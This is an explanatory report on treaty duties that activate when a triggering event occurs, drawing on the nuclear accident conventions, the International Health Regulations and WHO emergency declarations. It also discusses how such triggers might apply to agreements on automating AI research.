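# Treaty obligations that activate on a triggering event, and what they offer for agreements on AI research automation

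## What is a dormant treaty obligation, and what parts does its trigger have?

The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents requires little of its parties in an ordinary year beyond keeping a contact point. If a reactor in one of these states releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country, the state must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where.

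A dormant obligation is a duty that states have already agreed to but that requires little or nothing of them until a stated event occurs. The trigger is the event or finding named in the treaty as the condition. Contract law has older and more exact terms for this arrangement. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of a set of model contract rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, defines a condition as a "future uncertain event" on which the parties make an obligation depend. A suspensive condition starts the duty when the event occurs, a resolutive condition ends it, and treaties use both.

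An ordinary treaty duty, such as a ban on a weapon or a yearly report, has no condition attached and applies from the day the treaty binds the state. A duty with a fixed start date is also unconditional, because the date is certain to come. In one of UNIDROIT's examples, a seller signs on 2 October and must deliver on 10 October. A transfer of property on the owner's death is unconditional too, since death is certain even though nobody knows the day. Finkenauer (2012), in *Condition and Time Term*, calls the distinction between dates and conditions rather theoretical in private law, since the same rules govern both. It matters more between states, because somebody usually has to decide whether an uncertain event has occurred, which is unnecessary for a date, and states can dispute that decision.

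A political promise can have the same if-then structure without creating a legal duty, if the governments did not intend to create one. The Samoa Ombudsman's *Definition of key terms* (2022), which draws on the United Nations' reference guide, gives as its first criterion for a treaty that the parties "intended to create legal rights and duties". Even a spoken promise from one foreign minister to another can bind as firmly as a treaty if both sides intended it to, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property.

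A condition can also be so loose that no duty exists. Suppose a document makes a sale effective if A decides to sell. UNIDROIT treats A as owing nothing, not even conditionally, because the sale depends entirely on A's own choice. If the choice instead belongs to a company board that cannot legally refuse without good reason, the obligation is real but conditional. The same problem arises in treaties with a self-judging clause, which lets the invoking state decide whether the condition is met. Under a reviewable clause, a court, panel or other outside body can examine whether it is met.

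### The six parts of a trigger

A working trigger needs an event, someone to notice it, someone to decide that it counts, and a provision for what happens if that decision never comes. An ordinary fire insurance policy has all four parts.

| Part | What the drafters must settle | A house insurance policy |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | Fire damages the house while the policy is running |
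| Detection | Who notices, and whom they must tell | The owner, who must report the fire within a set number of days |
| Determination | Who formally decides that the event has occurred | The insurer, on a loss adjuster's advice; the owner can go to court |
| Default rule | What follows if the deciding body takes no decision | Under one policy the owner gets nothing until she sues; under another, the claim succeeds after thirty days' silence |
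| Duty | What someone must now do | The insurer pays for repairs, up to a limit |
| End | When the duty stops | The insurer has paid in full, or has reached the limit |

A dormant obligation may still require a little in years when nothing triggers it, just as an insured owner pays premiums throughout. In treaties, this is usually a contact point, a routine report or some monitoring.

Fire is easy to define as a trigger, but most of the events that worry governments are harder to define. A condition that closely tracks the real danger tends to be hard to verify, while one that anybody can verify, such as a set number of cases or kilograms, may miss the danger or be met when there is none. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes this problem for conditions that would relax limits on AI, but it applies to triggers in general.

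Detection and determination are separate parts because they often fall to people with opposed interests. The owner wants the fire to count, while the insurer does not. With treaties, a single government can face this conflict, because the state best placed to notice a reactor accident or an outbreak is often the one that will bear the duty and be embarrassed by the event. The event may also have happened before anyone knew of it. Finkenauer notes that lawyers traditionally refuse to call such a past event a condition, since it is unknown but no longer uncertain, though the French and Spanish codes he describes allowed it. Treaty drafters can avoid this problem by making the duty start when a state learns of the event.

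Anyone who gains or loses by a trigger also has a motive to manipulate it. UNIDROIT gives the example of a software licence that depends on an independent engineer's approval. If the licensor regrets the bargain and bribes the engineer to refuse, the rules bar it from relying on the refusal. They would also bar it from relying on an approval if it had bribed the engineer to approve bad software. This rule does not by itself oblige either side to help bring the event about. A companion rule forbids either side, while the condition is pending, to damage in bad faith what the other would be entitled to if the condition were met. According to Finkenauer, the ban on forcing or blocking a condition goes back to Roman law and is generally accepted in Europe today. However, these rules are for private contracts, and a state accused of hiding an outbreak could fairly reply that it never agreed to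 them. Another government would have to argue for a similar result from the general duty of good faith in treaty law.

The parties can set a deadline after which the trigger can no longer fire. For example, a share sale might take effect only if all permits arrive by 30 January. The parties can also choose whether the duty, once triggered, applies retroactively from the date of the agreement. Under UNIDROIT's rules, it does not unless they agree otherwise.

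### The treaty law behind the trigger

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies most of the basic terms. A state commonly accepts a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind the state to carry it out. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes signature as a sign of willingness to continue, with the one immediate effect that the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the state's consent to be bound. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

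A state is a party to a treaty only when it has accepted the treaty as binding and the treaty is in force for it. A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have accepted it. Negotiators normally write the condition for this into the text, often a number of ratifications. If they do not, Article 24 of the Vienna rules requires the consent of every negotiating state. Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so, while states outside it owe nothing without their own consent. Treaties do not normally apply retroactively, so an accident that was over before the treaty took effect for a state would not usually trigger that state's obligations.

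An amendment changes a treaty's text and, unless the treaty provides otherwise, binds only the states that accept it. A treaty can therefore split, with new rules among the states that accepted the change and old rules between them and the rest. Avoiding this split is a large part of the legal case for dormant obligations. States consent once, in calm conditions, to a duty that takes effect when a specified event occurs, and they don't have to ratify it again at that point. However, they must describe the event years ahead, and they may never have seen one like it.

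States can also acquire duties through the UN Security Council. The United Nations' *Chapter V*, the part of the UN Charter on the Council, gives it fifteen members: five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two years each. All UN members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so a decision can bind a state that voted against it or had no seat on the Council. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that abstains does not block the resolution, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains.

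The veto makes the default rule in a Council text unusually important. Each permanent member can keep a duty dormant if it begins only when the Council votes for it, but can make sure the duty begins if only a Council vote can stop it. Some of the Council's sanctions committees, which decide by consensus, have tried a similar reversal. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a commentary on Council procedure, describes a practice of "negative consensus", in which a proposal passes unless the members reject it by consensus, so a single supporter can save it and a single objector can no longer block it. The practice is not widespread, and it has critics. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, objected to the similar mechanism in the 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, arguing that others could copy it to defeat the veto of all five permanent members.

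### What happens when a trigger fires

The precedents differ in what event triggers them and who judges whether it has happened, but they are easiest to sort by effect. The simplest triggers start a duty. A reactor accident starts a duty to notify, and an armed attack on an ally starts a duty to assist under a mutual defence clause. The law of war is the oldest large group of treaties with this kind of trigger. The United Nations' International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, has noted that treaties on the conduct of armed conflict apply "in the event of such conflicts". A government can therefore be party to detailed rules on fighting for generations without having to use most of them.

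Other triggers restore or tighten duties that states already know. The Iran resolution provided for snapback, the return of UN sanctions that the Council had lifted. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, the parties can tighten an existing limit after a scientific review. Such duties are easier to draft than completely new ones because the affected governments and firms have seen the obligation, or something close to it, in operation.

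Some triggers bring an entire treaty into force. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions will take effect only when every state on a named list has ratified it. Its trigger is therefore the consent of those governments, any of which can withhold it, and does not depend on any danger arising. Other triggers activate a single obligation. Under a challenge inspection provision, such as the one in the chemical weapons treaty, one state's suspicion of a breach obliges another to admit inspectors at short notice.

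The remaining triggers release a state from its duties. The standard form is the supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Finke surveyed the ending provisions of arms-control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. The provisions mainly deal with a single state that wants to leave early. A state may be quicker to announce an event that would release it from duties than to admit one that would impose them.

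### Why some people want duties tied to AI research automation

AI research automation is the share or kind of AI research and development work that AI systems do with little or no human help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and preparing data), running them, and analysing the results. Automation can affect any of these stages, and ranges from a researcher asking a system for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out every stage.

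The argument for attaching duties to AI research automation is about speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems do more of the research, which yields better AI systems that do still more of it. If the loop is strong enough, years of progress could fit into months or less. They fear that society could not adapt in time, that people would lose oversight of the systems, and that whoever held the lead could escape the usual checks on power. They think ordinary policymaking would be too slow, so they want preparations made in advance and "activated as evidence about benefits and risks emerges". Their proposal is for policymakers in general and isn't limited to treaties, but it very nearly matches the definition of a dormant obligation. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and in places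 mixed. Diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time could each weaken the loop.

Some proposals already have this graduated form. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", reviews schemes whose requirements rise at successive thresholds. In some of these schemes, only an international institution could develop systems at the highest level. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) wants companies and governments to file if-then plans before a crisis, because otherwise they may first hold the critical conversations during one. He does not ask for a treaty, and thinks transparency about these plans may substantially improve coordination without legal commitment.

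Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers disagree about the risks, the timing and whether a self-reinforcing loop of AI improving AI is possible at all. This disagreement favors a dormant obligation, which imposes little burden if its triggering event never happens, but it also makes that event hard to define. Drafters could use a milestone trigger, which fires when AI systems reach a stated level of capability or research automation, or an incident trigger, which fires when an AI system causes or nearly causes a stated kind of harm.

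## When must a state report a nuclear accident, and have states done so?

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away. Staff first looked for a leak at their own plant. Swedish experts then worked out from the wind that the material had come from the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government admitted to an accident that evening. Neighbouring governments had lost two days in which they could have told farmers to keep cattle indoors and begun checking milk.

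The member states of the IAEA responded with two treaties. The agency's General Conference met in special session from 24 to 26 September, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and adopted both on the last day, exactly five months after the explosion. The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had already issued on reporting accidents and on emergency help. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented immediately, according to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, and several other governments promised to apply the treaty provisionally. It took effect on 27 October 1986, and the Soviet Union ratified it in December.

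The notification treaty now has 136 parties, made up of 132 states and four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The treaty on emergency help had 128 parties in November 2023, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2023). North Korea signed in 1986 and said it would apply both treaties provisionally, but it is not on the Nuclear Energy Agency's list of parties to the notification treaty.

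### The test for reporting

Under Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), the duty to report applies to an accident at a listed kind of facility or activity if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, and it must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

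The list of facilities covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those aboard submarines, and every plant in the nuclear fuel cycle, including those that reprocess spent fuel. It also covers waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes used in medicine, farming, industry and research, and radioisotopes that power spacecraft. A private company's facility counts if the company is under the state's jurisdiction or control.

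The border test is much looser because it sets no numerical threshold for the radioactivity released or the dose to people abroad. It does favour early reporting, since a release need only be likely and its effect on another country need only be possible. A government whose reactor is losing its cooling should therefore report before anything has leaked. But the convention leaves room for regulators to disagree about whether an effect such as faint contamination of milk is significant. It does not define "accident" either, so lawyers can argue about whether the word covers a missile strike.

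Once the test is met, Article 2 requires the state first to notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith", and then to "promptly" send the technical data listed in Article 5: the cause, the likely course of the accident, the quantity and composition of the release and the height it reached, current and forecast weather, monitoring results, and any measures to protect people outside the site. A neighbour can use these data to calculate where the plume will go and when it will arrive. However, the duty covers only data "as then available" to the reporting state, so a government that has not measured its release does not break Article 5 by failing to send figures.

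The IAEA must immediately pass the first notice on to the parties, its own members and any other state at risk. The reporting state must keep its information up to date and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected parties. Each party's contact point must be reachable at any hour.

The list of facilities whose accidents states must report does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents outside the list. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states separately promised to do so, and the United Kingdom repeated the promise when it ratified, saying that it "would in practice notify" the IAEA and affected states. In declarations collected by Verdragenbank, India called the convention defective for leaving out weapons and weapon tests, and said it ratified only because of the five governments' assurances. It added that its policy is to give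 such public declarations the same validity as other international commitments. Egypt and Sri Lanka also said they read the treaty in the light of those assurances. The five states' commitment to report weapons accidents is therefore political, unlike the legal duty to report reactor accidents.

Italy and Saudi Arabia objected to the border test. They wanted states to report every accident, including those with purely domestic effects, which would have spared governments from judging the consequences abroad. The European Community's 1987 alert system instead requires a member state to notify the others when it intends to take measures to protect its population from a radiological accident. This trigger is easier to check, because an evacuation or a distribution of iodine tablets is hard to hide. However, a government that wants to keep an accident secret can avoid the duty by leaving its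 own people unprotected for longer.

### Who checks the state that has to report

The state where the accident happened decides whether it meets the threshold for reporting. The convention gives the IAEA no power to declare that a reportable accident has occurred, or to send anyone to investigate. (The IAEA's special inspections belong to a different system, meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.) If the government decides that the threshold has not been met, or puts off deciding, the convention provides no other way to activate the duty to report.

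A party that thinks another has broken the rules can ask for consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within a year, it can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. That is too slow to help in an emergency, though the prospect of a judgment might still deter states from concealing an accident. But Article 11 lets states opt out of this procedure when they join, and more than thirty parties have done so, including China, France, India, Iran, Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

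If a state does not report an accident, other countries may still detect it. Wind carries radioactive particles, and air filters catch them at concentrations far too low to hurt anyone. The mix of isotopes can also show whether they came from a reactor, a reprocessing plant or a single industrial source. Many governments run monitoring networks for their own protection. The 1986 convention's drafters seem to have counted on such monitoring where no reporting duty existed. Under Article 8, a party that has no nuclear activities but borders a non-party with a nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to study setting up a monitoring system.

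The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna receives the notices and passes them on. Its main tools, according to the IAEA, are a secure information exchange for national authorities and a network of countries that have registered help they could send. In an article reprinted by Energy Jobline (2026), the centre's director says that more than 1,500 users from 173 member states rely on these systems. The same article praises prompt notification of an event that had no effect on public safety. At least some governments, then, report events well below the legal threshold, which suggests that states may still report under a vague test when reporting is routine and has few downsides.

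### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's east coast. The operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed, but the tsunami that followed cut the power supply, which stopped the cooling of three reactors (Čavoški 2013, *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*). An explosion occurred within days. The accident reached level 7, the highest on the international scale for nuclear events. By 12 April the plant had released roughly 370,000 terabecquerels of radioactivity, compared with 5.2 million at Chernobyl.

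Japan reported the accident under the convention, starting on the day of the earthquake, according to the account its government gave the IAEA that June. Most foreign help came through direct arrangements with other governments rather than a formal request under the assistance treaty. The sharpest complaint about notification came after the plant's operator deliberately released more than 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea in early April, to make room for more radioactive water. South Korea protested that nobody had told it beforehand. Japan considered the water too weakly radioactive to matter abroad. The convention's threshold for reporting is vague and each state applies it itself, so a government can make that judgment even during an accident it is already reporting.

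Governments also found that the IAEA needed to do more than relay information. In September 2011 its members agreed that in future emergencies the agency should also analyse the information and set out how the accident might develop. They did this through an action plan, without amending the convention.

Fukushima is weak evidence that the duty changes behaviour, because Japan could not have hidden the accident. Television crews were filming the plant, and within about two weeks monitoring stations across the northern hemisphere had detected traces of the release. A better test is an accident that a government might hope to hide.

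A nuclear accident probably happened in September 2017. Around the start of October, air filters in most European countries began to show ruthenium-106, a fission product that monitors rarely detect on its own. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) compiled about 1,100 measurements of air and 200 of material deposited on the ground in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. Concentrations in the air ranged from less than 0.000001 to 0.176 becquerels per cubic metre, with the peak in Romania. Even the highest was harmless, but such a wide spread of ruthenium implied a very large release, which they estimated at about 250 terabecquerels.

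To find the source, Masson and colleagues traced the spread of the plume back in time and studied the chemistry of the particles. Both indicated a source in the southern Urals in Russia, and they ruled out Romania and a crashed satellite. A damaged reactor releases many isotopes together, but this material was almost pure ruthenium, which suggested a late stage in the reprocessing of spent fuel. The fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier, which is unusually recent for reprocessing and would fit an attempt to make a strong cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy. Mayak, a large reprocessing complex in the region, was the obvious candidate.

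Russia has never accepted this. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said that none of its plants had had an accident, and a commission it set up favoured the satellite explanation. But Russia's weather service published readings from late September that showed raised levels near Mayak. The IAEA asked European governments for their measurements and whether they knew of any event that could explain them, and no government reported one. No state has invoked the notification duty for this release, the largest unexplained one since the convention came into force.

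Russia seems to have been obliged to report the release if the plant's operators knew its scale. Reprocessing plants are on the convention's Article 1 list, and the material certainly crossed borders. Russia's best legal argument would have been that the levels abroad were harmless and therefore had no safety significance. But the convention covers releases that "could" be significant for another state's safety, and operators who had just lost that much ruthenium could not have known how thinly the wind would spread it. No outside body had the authority to rule on the question, however, and Russia had opted out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it ratified the convention in 1986.

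Defenders of the convention can reply that the vague threshold matters less than it appears to, because other countries' monitors will detect a release that a government doesn't report. The ruthenium case partly supports them, since outsiders knew within weeks that a large release had happened and roughly where. A state that expects to be found out has good reason to report first, because it will face questions anyway and will get some credit for early notice. This argument is strongest for a major reactor accident, where the plume is unmistakable and the damage at home forces a public response.

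Outside monitoring makes it hard for a state to keep denying a large accident, but it is a much weaker check on smaller ones. The published work that tied the ruthenium to the southern Urals appeared almost two years after the release, and Russia's reputation suffered but it faced no legal consequences. Detection abroad also comes too late to serve the convention's main purpose, which is to warn neighbours before the plume arrives. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident only after radioactive material had reached Sweden, so it did not get the hours of notice that the duty to notify "forthwith" was meant to secure.

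### Asking for help

Under the second treaty, the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the duty begins when a state asks for help, a trigger that hardly anyone could dispute. The state can ask whether or not the emergency began on its own territory, and the emergency does not have to cross a border. The state that decides whether to ask is also the one that would receive the help, so it has far less reason to stay silent.

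The resulting duty is limited. A state that receives a request must "promptly decide and notify" the requesting state whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Outside emergencies, each party must, within its capabilities, tell the IAEA which experts and equipment it could make available. The agency has to do more when asked for help. It must supply the resources it has set aside, pass the request on to others who may be able to help, and coordinate the effort if the requesting state wishes.

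The state that requests help takes on most of the obligations, evidently to make foreign teams less hesitant to come. It directs the operation on its territory, provides local facilities and protects the visiting staff and their equipment. It reimburses the helpers unless they waive their costs. It also gives them immunity from prosecution for what they do on duty and takes over most legal claims against them, though states can opt out of the immunity and claims provisions when they join.

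The first important use of the assistance treaty came a year after its adoption. In September 1987 scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a caesium-137 source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic and broke it open. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. Brazil asked for help under the treaty even though it did not ratify the 1986 conventions until 1990. It could do so because the treaty has the IAEA respond to requests from the agency's member states as well as from parties to the treaty. The accident would not have triggered the duty to notify, since the danger stayed inside Brazil. Most later requests have also followed small, local emergencies. Panama asked for help in 2001 after a hospital overdosed radiotherapy patients, and Peru did in 2012 after an industrial source injured workers. In these cases the governments wanted specialist doctors and equipment that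 they lacked. No state has yet requested help under the treaty after an accident on Chernobyl's scale.

### Nuclear sites under attack

Both treaties assume that a functioning government is in charge of the damaged site. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since March 2022, and the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) objects that their presence prevents Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory control. If a reactor there leaked, Article 1 would require the state with "jurisdiction or control" to report it. Ukraine has legal jurisdiction, Russia has physical control, and both are parties, so a natural reading would bind both. Each would find it hard to send a notice that the other accepted.

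Ukraine has kept the IAEA informed since the invasion began, and the agency has stationed its own staff at the plant. The Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience* reprints IAEA statements that include the staff's reports of shelling in September 2025. By early October that year, the plant had relied on emergency back-up electricity for ten days. Fukushima's meltdowns began with a loss of power, so the plant was close to the point at which a release is "likely", but its generators kept working. The IAEA has reported no release from the plant large enough to matter abroad, so the binding duty to notify has probably not yet arisen, and Ukraine's reports appear to be voluntary. Ukraine has also requested and received equipment and expert help through the IAEA's assistance network. In June 2022 the agency's head linked that work to the two conventions, which is the closest either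 has come to being formally used in this war.

Other governments have made their own preparations rather than rely on being notified. When parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty on how states run their plants, discussed Ukraine, they recalled both 1986 conventions. According to *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, some parties were also revising their own emergency plans and monitoring the situation.

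After fighting spread in Iran in early 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its governing board in March that its incident centre was trying to reach the country's nuclear regulator but had received no response. Iran has been a party to the notification treaty since 2000, but its silence was not in itself a breach, because the duty to notify applies only when there has been an accident. The IAEA had no indication at that point that any nuclear facility had been hit. It reported that monitors in the countries bordering Iran showed normal radiation levels there, but it had stopped all its verification work on the ground in Iran in February. In June the IAEA (2026) reported that the centre was running around the clock and that safety experts were on standby to go to the region, though under the assistance treaty a government would have to request them.

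## Who decides that an outbreak is an international health emergency?

Under the 1986 nuclear convention, the government that has had an accident judges whether reporting is required. The International Health Regulations, the main binding rules on the spread of disease across borders, divide the decision in two. A government decides whether an event on its territory is serious enough to notify to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. WHO's Director-General then decides whether it is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

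This division dates from 2005. WHO's members had adopted common quarantine rules in 1951, but by the end of the century the rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report the unfamiliar pneumonia that appeared in Guangdong in late 2002. The disease, SARS, spread to more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. The revised regulations apply to any event that could spread disease internationally, whatever its cause, and now have 197 parties. If a notice concerns radiation, WHO must pass it on to the IAEA.

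### The duty to notify within 24 hours

Article 6 requires each state to assess events on its territory with a flow chart, set out in Annex 2, and to notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. Four diseases skip the chart's questions, so that even one case is notifiable: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For any other event of possible international concern, officials ask four questions:

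1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Any two "yes" answers oblige the state to notify. Officials must always put certain diseases through the questions, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola.

Suppose a hospital in a river port admits eleven dockworkers with high fever and failing kidneys within nine days. Three die, a nurse falls ill, and the laboratory rules out every disease it can test for. The impact is serious, and a fatal illness of unknown cause is unusual, so the government can already answer "yes" to two of the questions and must notify the World Health Organization. It doesn't need to know whether the illness can spread abroad.

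Now suppose the laboratory identifies leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from water contaminated by rats. The port sees cases after every flood, and antibiotics work. The deaths may still make the impact serious, but the outbreak is no longer unusual, and the infection rarely passes between people. With only one "yes", the government has no duty to notify WHO, though it should keep WHO advised and reassess if the facts change. But if an official expects the country downstream to turn away ships, the answer to the fourth question is also "yes", and the government must notify WHO.

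That fourth question is odd because it asks officials to predict how other governments will behave. It also turns the main reason for hiding an outbreak, the fear of losing trade and tourists, into one of the two "yes" answers that require a government to report it.

The 24 hours run from the assessment, so a slow assessment delays the duty to notify. Annex 1 limits the delay by requiring national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Neither limit helps much if a local hospital or city government keeps the news from national authorities.

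In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein and colleagues (2011) tested whether officials agree on how to use the chart. They asked the national contact offices of 193 states which of ten fictitious events were notifiable, and 74% replied. A panel of experts judged the same events separately. On the five events that the panel considered notifiable, a median of 82% of the offices agreed with it. On the other five, the median was 51%, little better than chance, mostly because many offices would have notified events that the panel would not.

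The chart therefore caught most of the events it should have, along with many others. False alarms are tolerable in an early warning system because an unnecessary notice takes up little of WHO's time. However, the officials were answering a questionnaire, without political pressure to protect tourism. The study is therefore weak evidence of what governments do when a notice would hurt them, though it is good evidence that the four questions are vague in borderline cases.

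### When the first report comes from somebody else

WHO can learn of an event even if the government concerned does not report it. Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from other sources, which in practice include newspapers, doctors' mailing lists and software that scans the internet for signs of disease. States must also tell WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, about infected people or contaminated goods that have crossed a border, so a neighbouring country may be the first to report an outbreak.

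WHO must check such a report with the government concerned before acting on it. Under Article 10, the government then has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the event. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO "should share" what it knows with other states, while taking the government's views into account.

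These rules weaken a government's control over the notification trigger without removing it. WHO can ask questions and warn others, but it cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them. It also depends on the affected state for most of the detail, such as laboratory results and case counts. A state that volunteers information gets some protection, because WHO generally may not share it with other states until certain conditions are met, such as the disease spreading internationally or the Director-General declaring an emergency.

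### How the Director-General declares an emergency

Article 1 defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Like the test for notification, the definition sets no threshold of cases or deaths. When deciding whether an event qualifies, the Director-General must consider the affected state's information, the Annex 2 chart, scientific evidence, the advice of an Emergency Committee, and the risk that the event will harm health, spread internationally or interfere with international traffic.

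If the Director-General thinks an emergency is occurring, he or she first consults the affected state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the committee what to recommend. If they haven't agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. The Director-General makes the final decision either way, so the affected state can delay a declaration but can't veto it. The Director-General has no deadline for deciding, and until he or she does, there is no emergency in the legal sense.

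The Director-General picks a committee of outside experts for each event, which should include one nominated by the affected state. The committee usually meets for an afternoon. WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) describes a February 2025 meeting on mpox, which fourteen of the sixteen members joined by video for five hours. WHO's lawyers explained the members' role, an ethics officer went over conflicts of interest, and affected governments could present their views. The members unanimously advised keeping the emergency in place, and the Director-General agreed.

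The WHO Director-General doesn't have to follow the emergency committee's advice. In July 2022, nine members of an mpox committee opposed a declaration and six supported one, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the emergency anyway.

| Emergency | Declared | How the decision came about |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | The committee's first meeting, within days of the virus being identified |
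| Polio | 5 May 2014 | The virus was crossing borders again after near-eradication |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | More than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | Scientists suspected a link to birth defects but had not proved it |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | The committee's fourth meeting |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | The committee's second meeting, after a split at the first |
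| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | Against the view of most committee members |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | The committee's first meeting |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Before any committee had met |

A declaration imposes little on states. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or tracing patients' contacts, but the regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless renewed. States may adopt stricter measures, although they must justify some of them to WHO. Most of the firm duties fall on WHO, which has to coordinate the response and, since the latest amendments, work to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines. Governments mainly get a highly public warning, which may help a health minister obtain money or emergency powers at home.

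*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen et al., 2020) examined how consistently committees had used the definition. It covered 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks, from H1N1 to COVID-19, and recorded which of the three criteria each statement relied on and in what words. The committees were often vague about the criteria, applied them inconsistently, and frequently did not explain which ones an outbreak had met. The study could examine only published statements. Members may have reasoned more carefully in their meetings, but a government trying to predict the next decision has only the statements to go on.

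During the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), the committee advised against declaring an international emergency even after the disease had crossed a border. In June 2019 a five-year-old boy and his grandmother died of Ebola after their family returned to Uganda from a funeral in the DRC. UN News' *Ebola : l'OMS ne juge pas nécessaire de déclarer une urgence* (2019) reports that the committee considered the outbreak an emergency for the DRC and the region, but found that it did not meet all three criteria and that the risk of spread beyond the region was low. The definition, however, does not require spread beyond a region. The committee changed its advice a month later, after a case in Goma, a Congolese city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border.

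One argument for leaving the committee this much freedom is that a declaration can do harm. It can lead other countries to close their borders and airlines to cancel flights, which hurts the affected country and makes it harder to bring in doctors. An expert who thinks that harm outweighs the benefit of an alert may reasonably vote against declaring. But the effects of a declaration aren't part of the definition, so a committee that weighs them has to express its answer as a finding about the disease.

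### The week's delay in January 2020

WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases from public sources. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website, and its monitoring system detected a message about the same pneumonia cluster on a mailing list for disease specialists. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit in Article 10. The rules on unofficial reports therefore partly worked. WHO knew of the outbreak within a day of the local announcement, but it still relied on China for information on how the virus was spreading.

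The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January, when China had reported more than 500 cases and a few had appeared abroad. Its members were divided. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency because there were so few cases outside China, and the Director-General did not declare one. He reconvened the committee a week later, when the virus had reached 18 other countries, and declared a PHEIC on 30 January.

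The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of outside experts set up at the request of WHO's members, reviewed these events in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). It concluded that the Director-General could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It was more critical of what followed the declaration, because most governments waited to see how the disease would develop and so lost the month of February. Many reacted only after 11 March, when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the regulations. The week's delay in declaring the emergency probably did less damage than governments' failure to do much in the weeks after the declaration.

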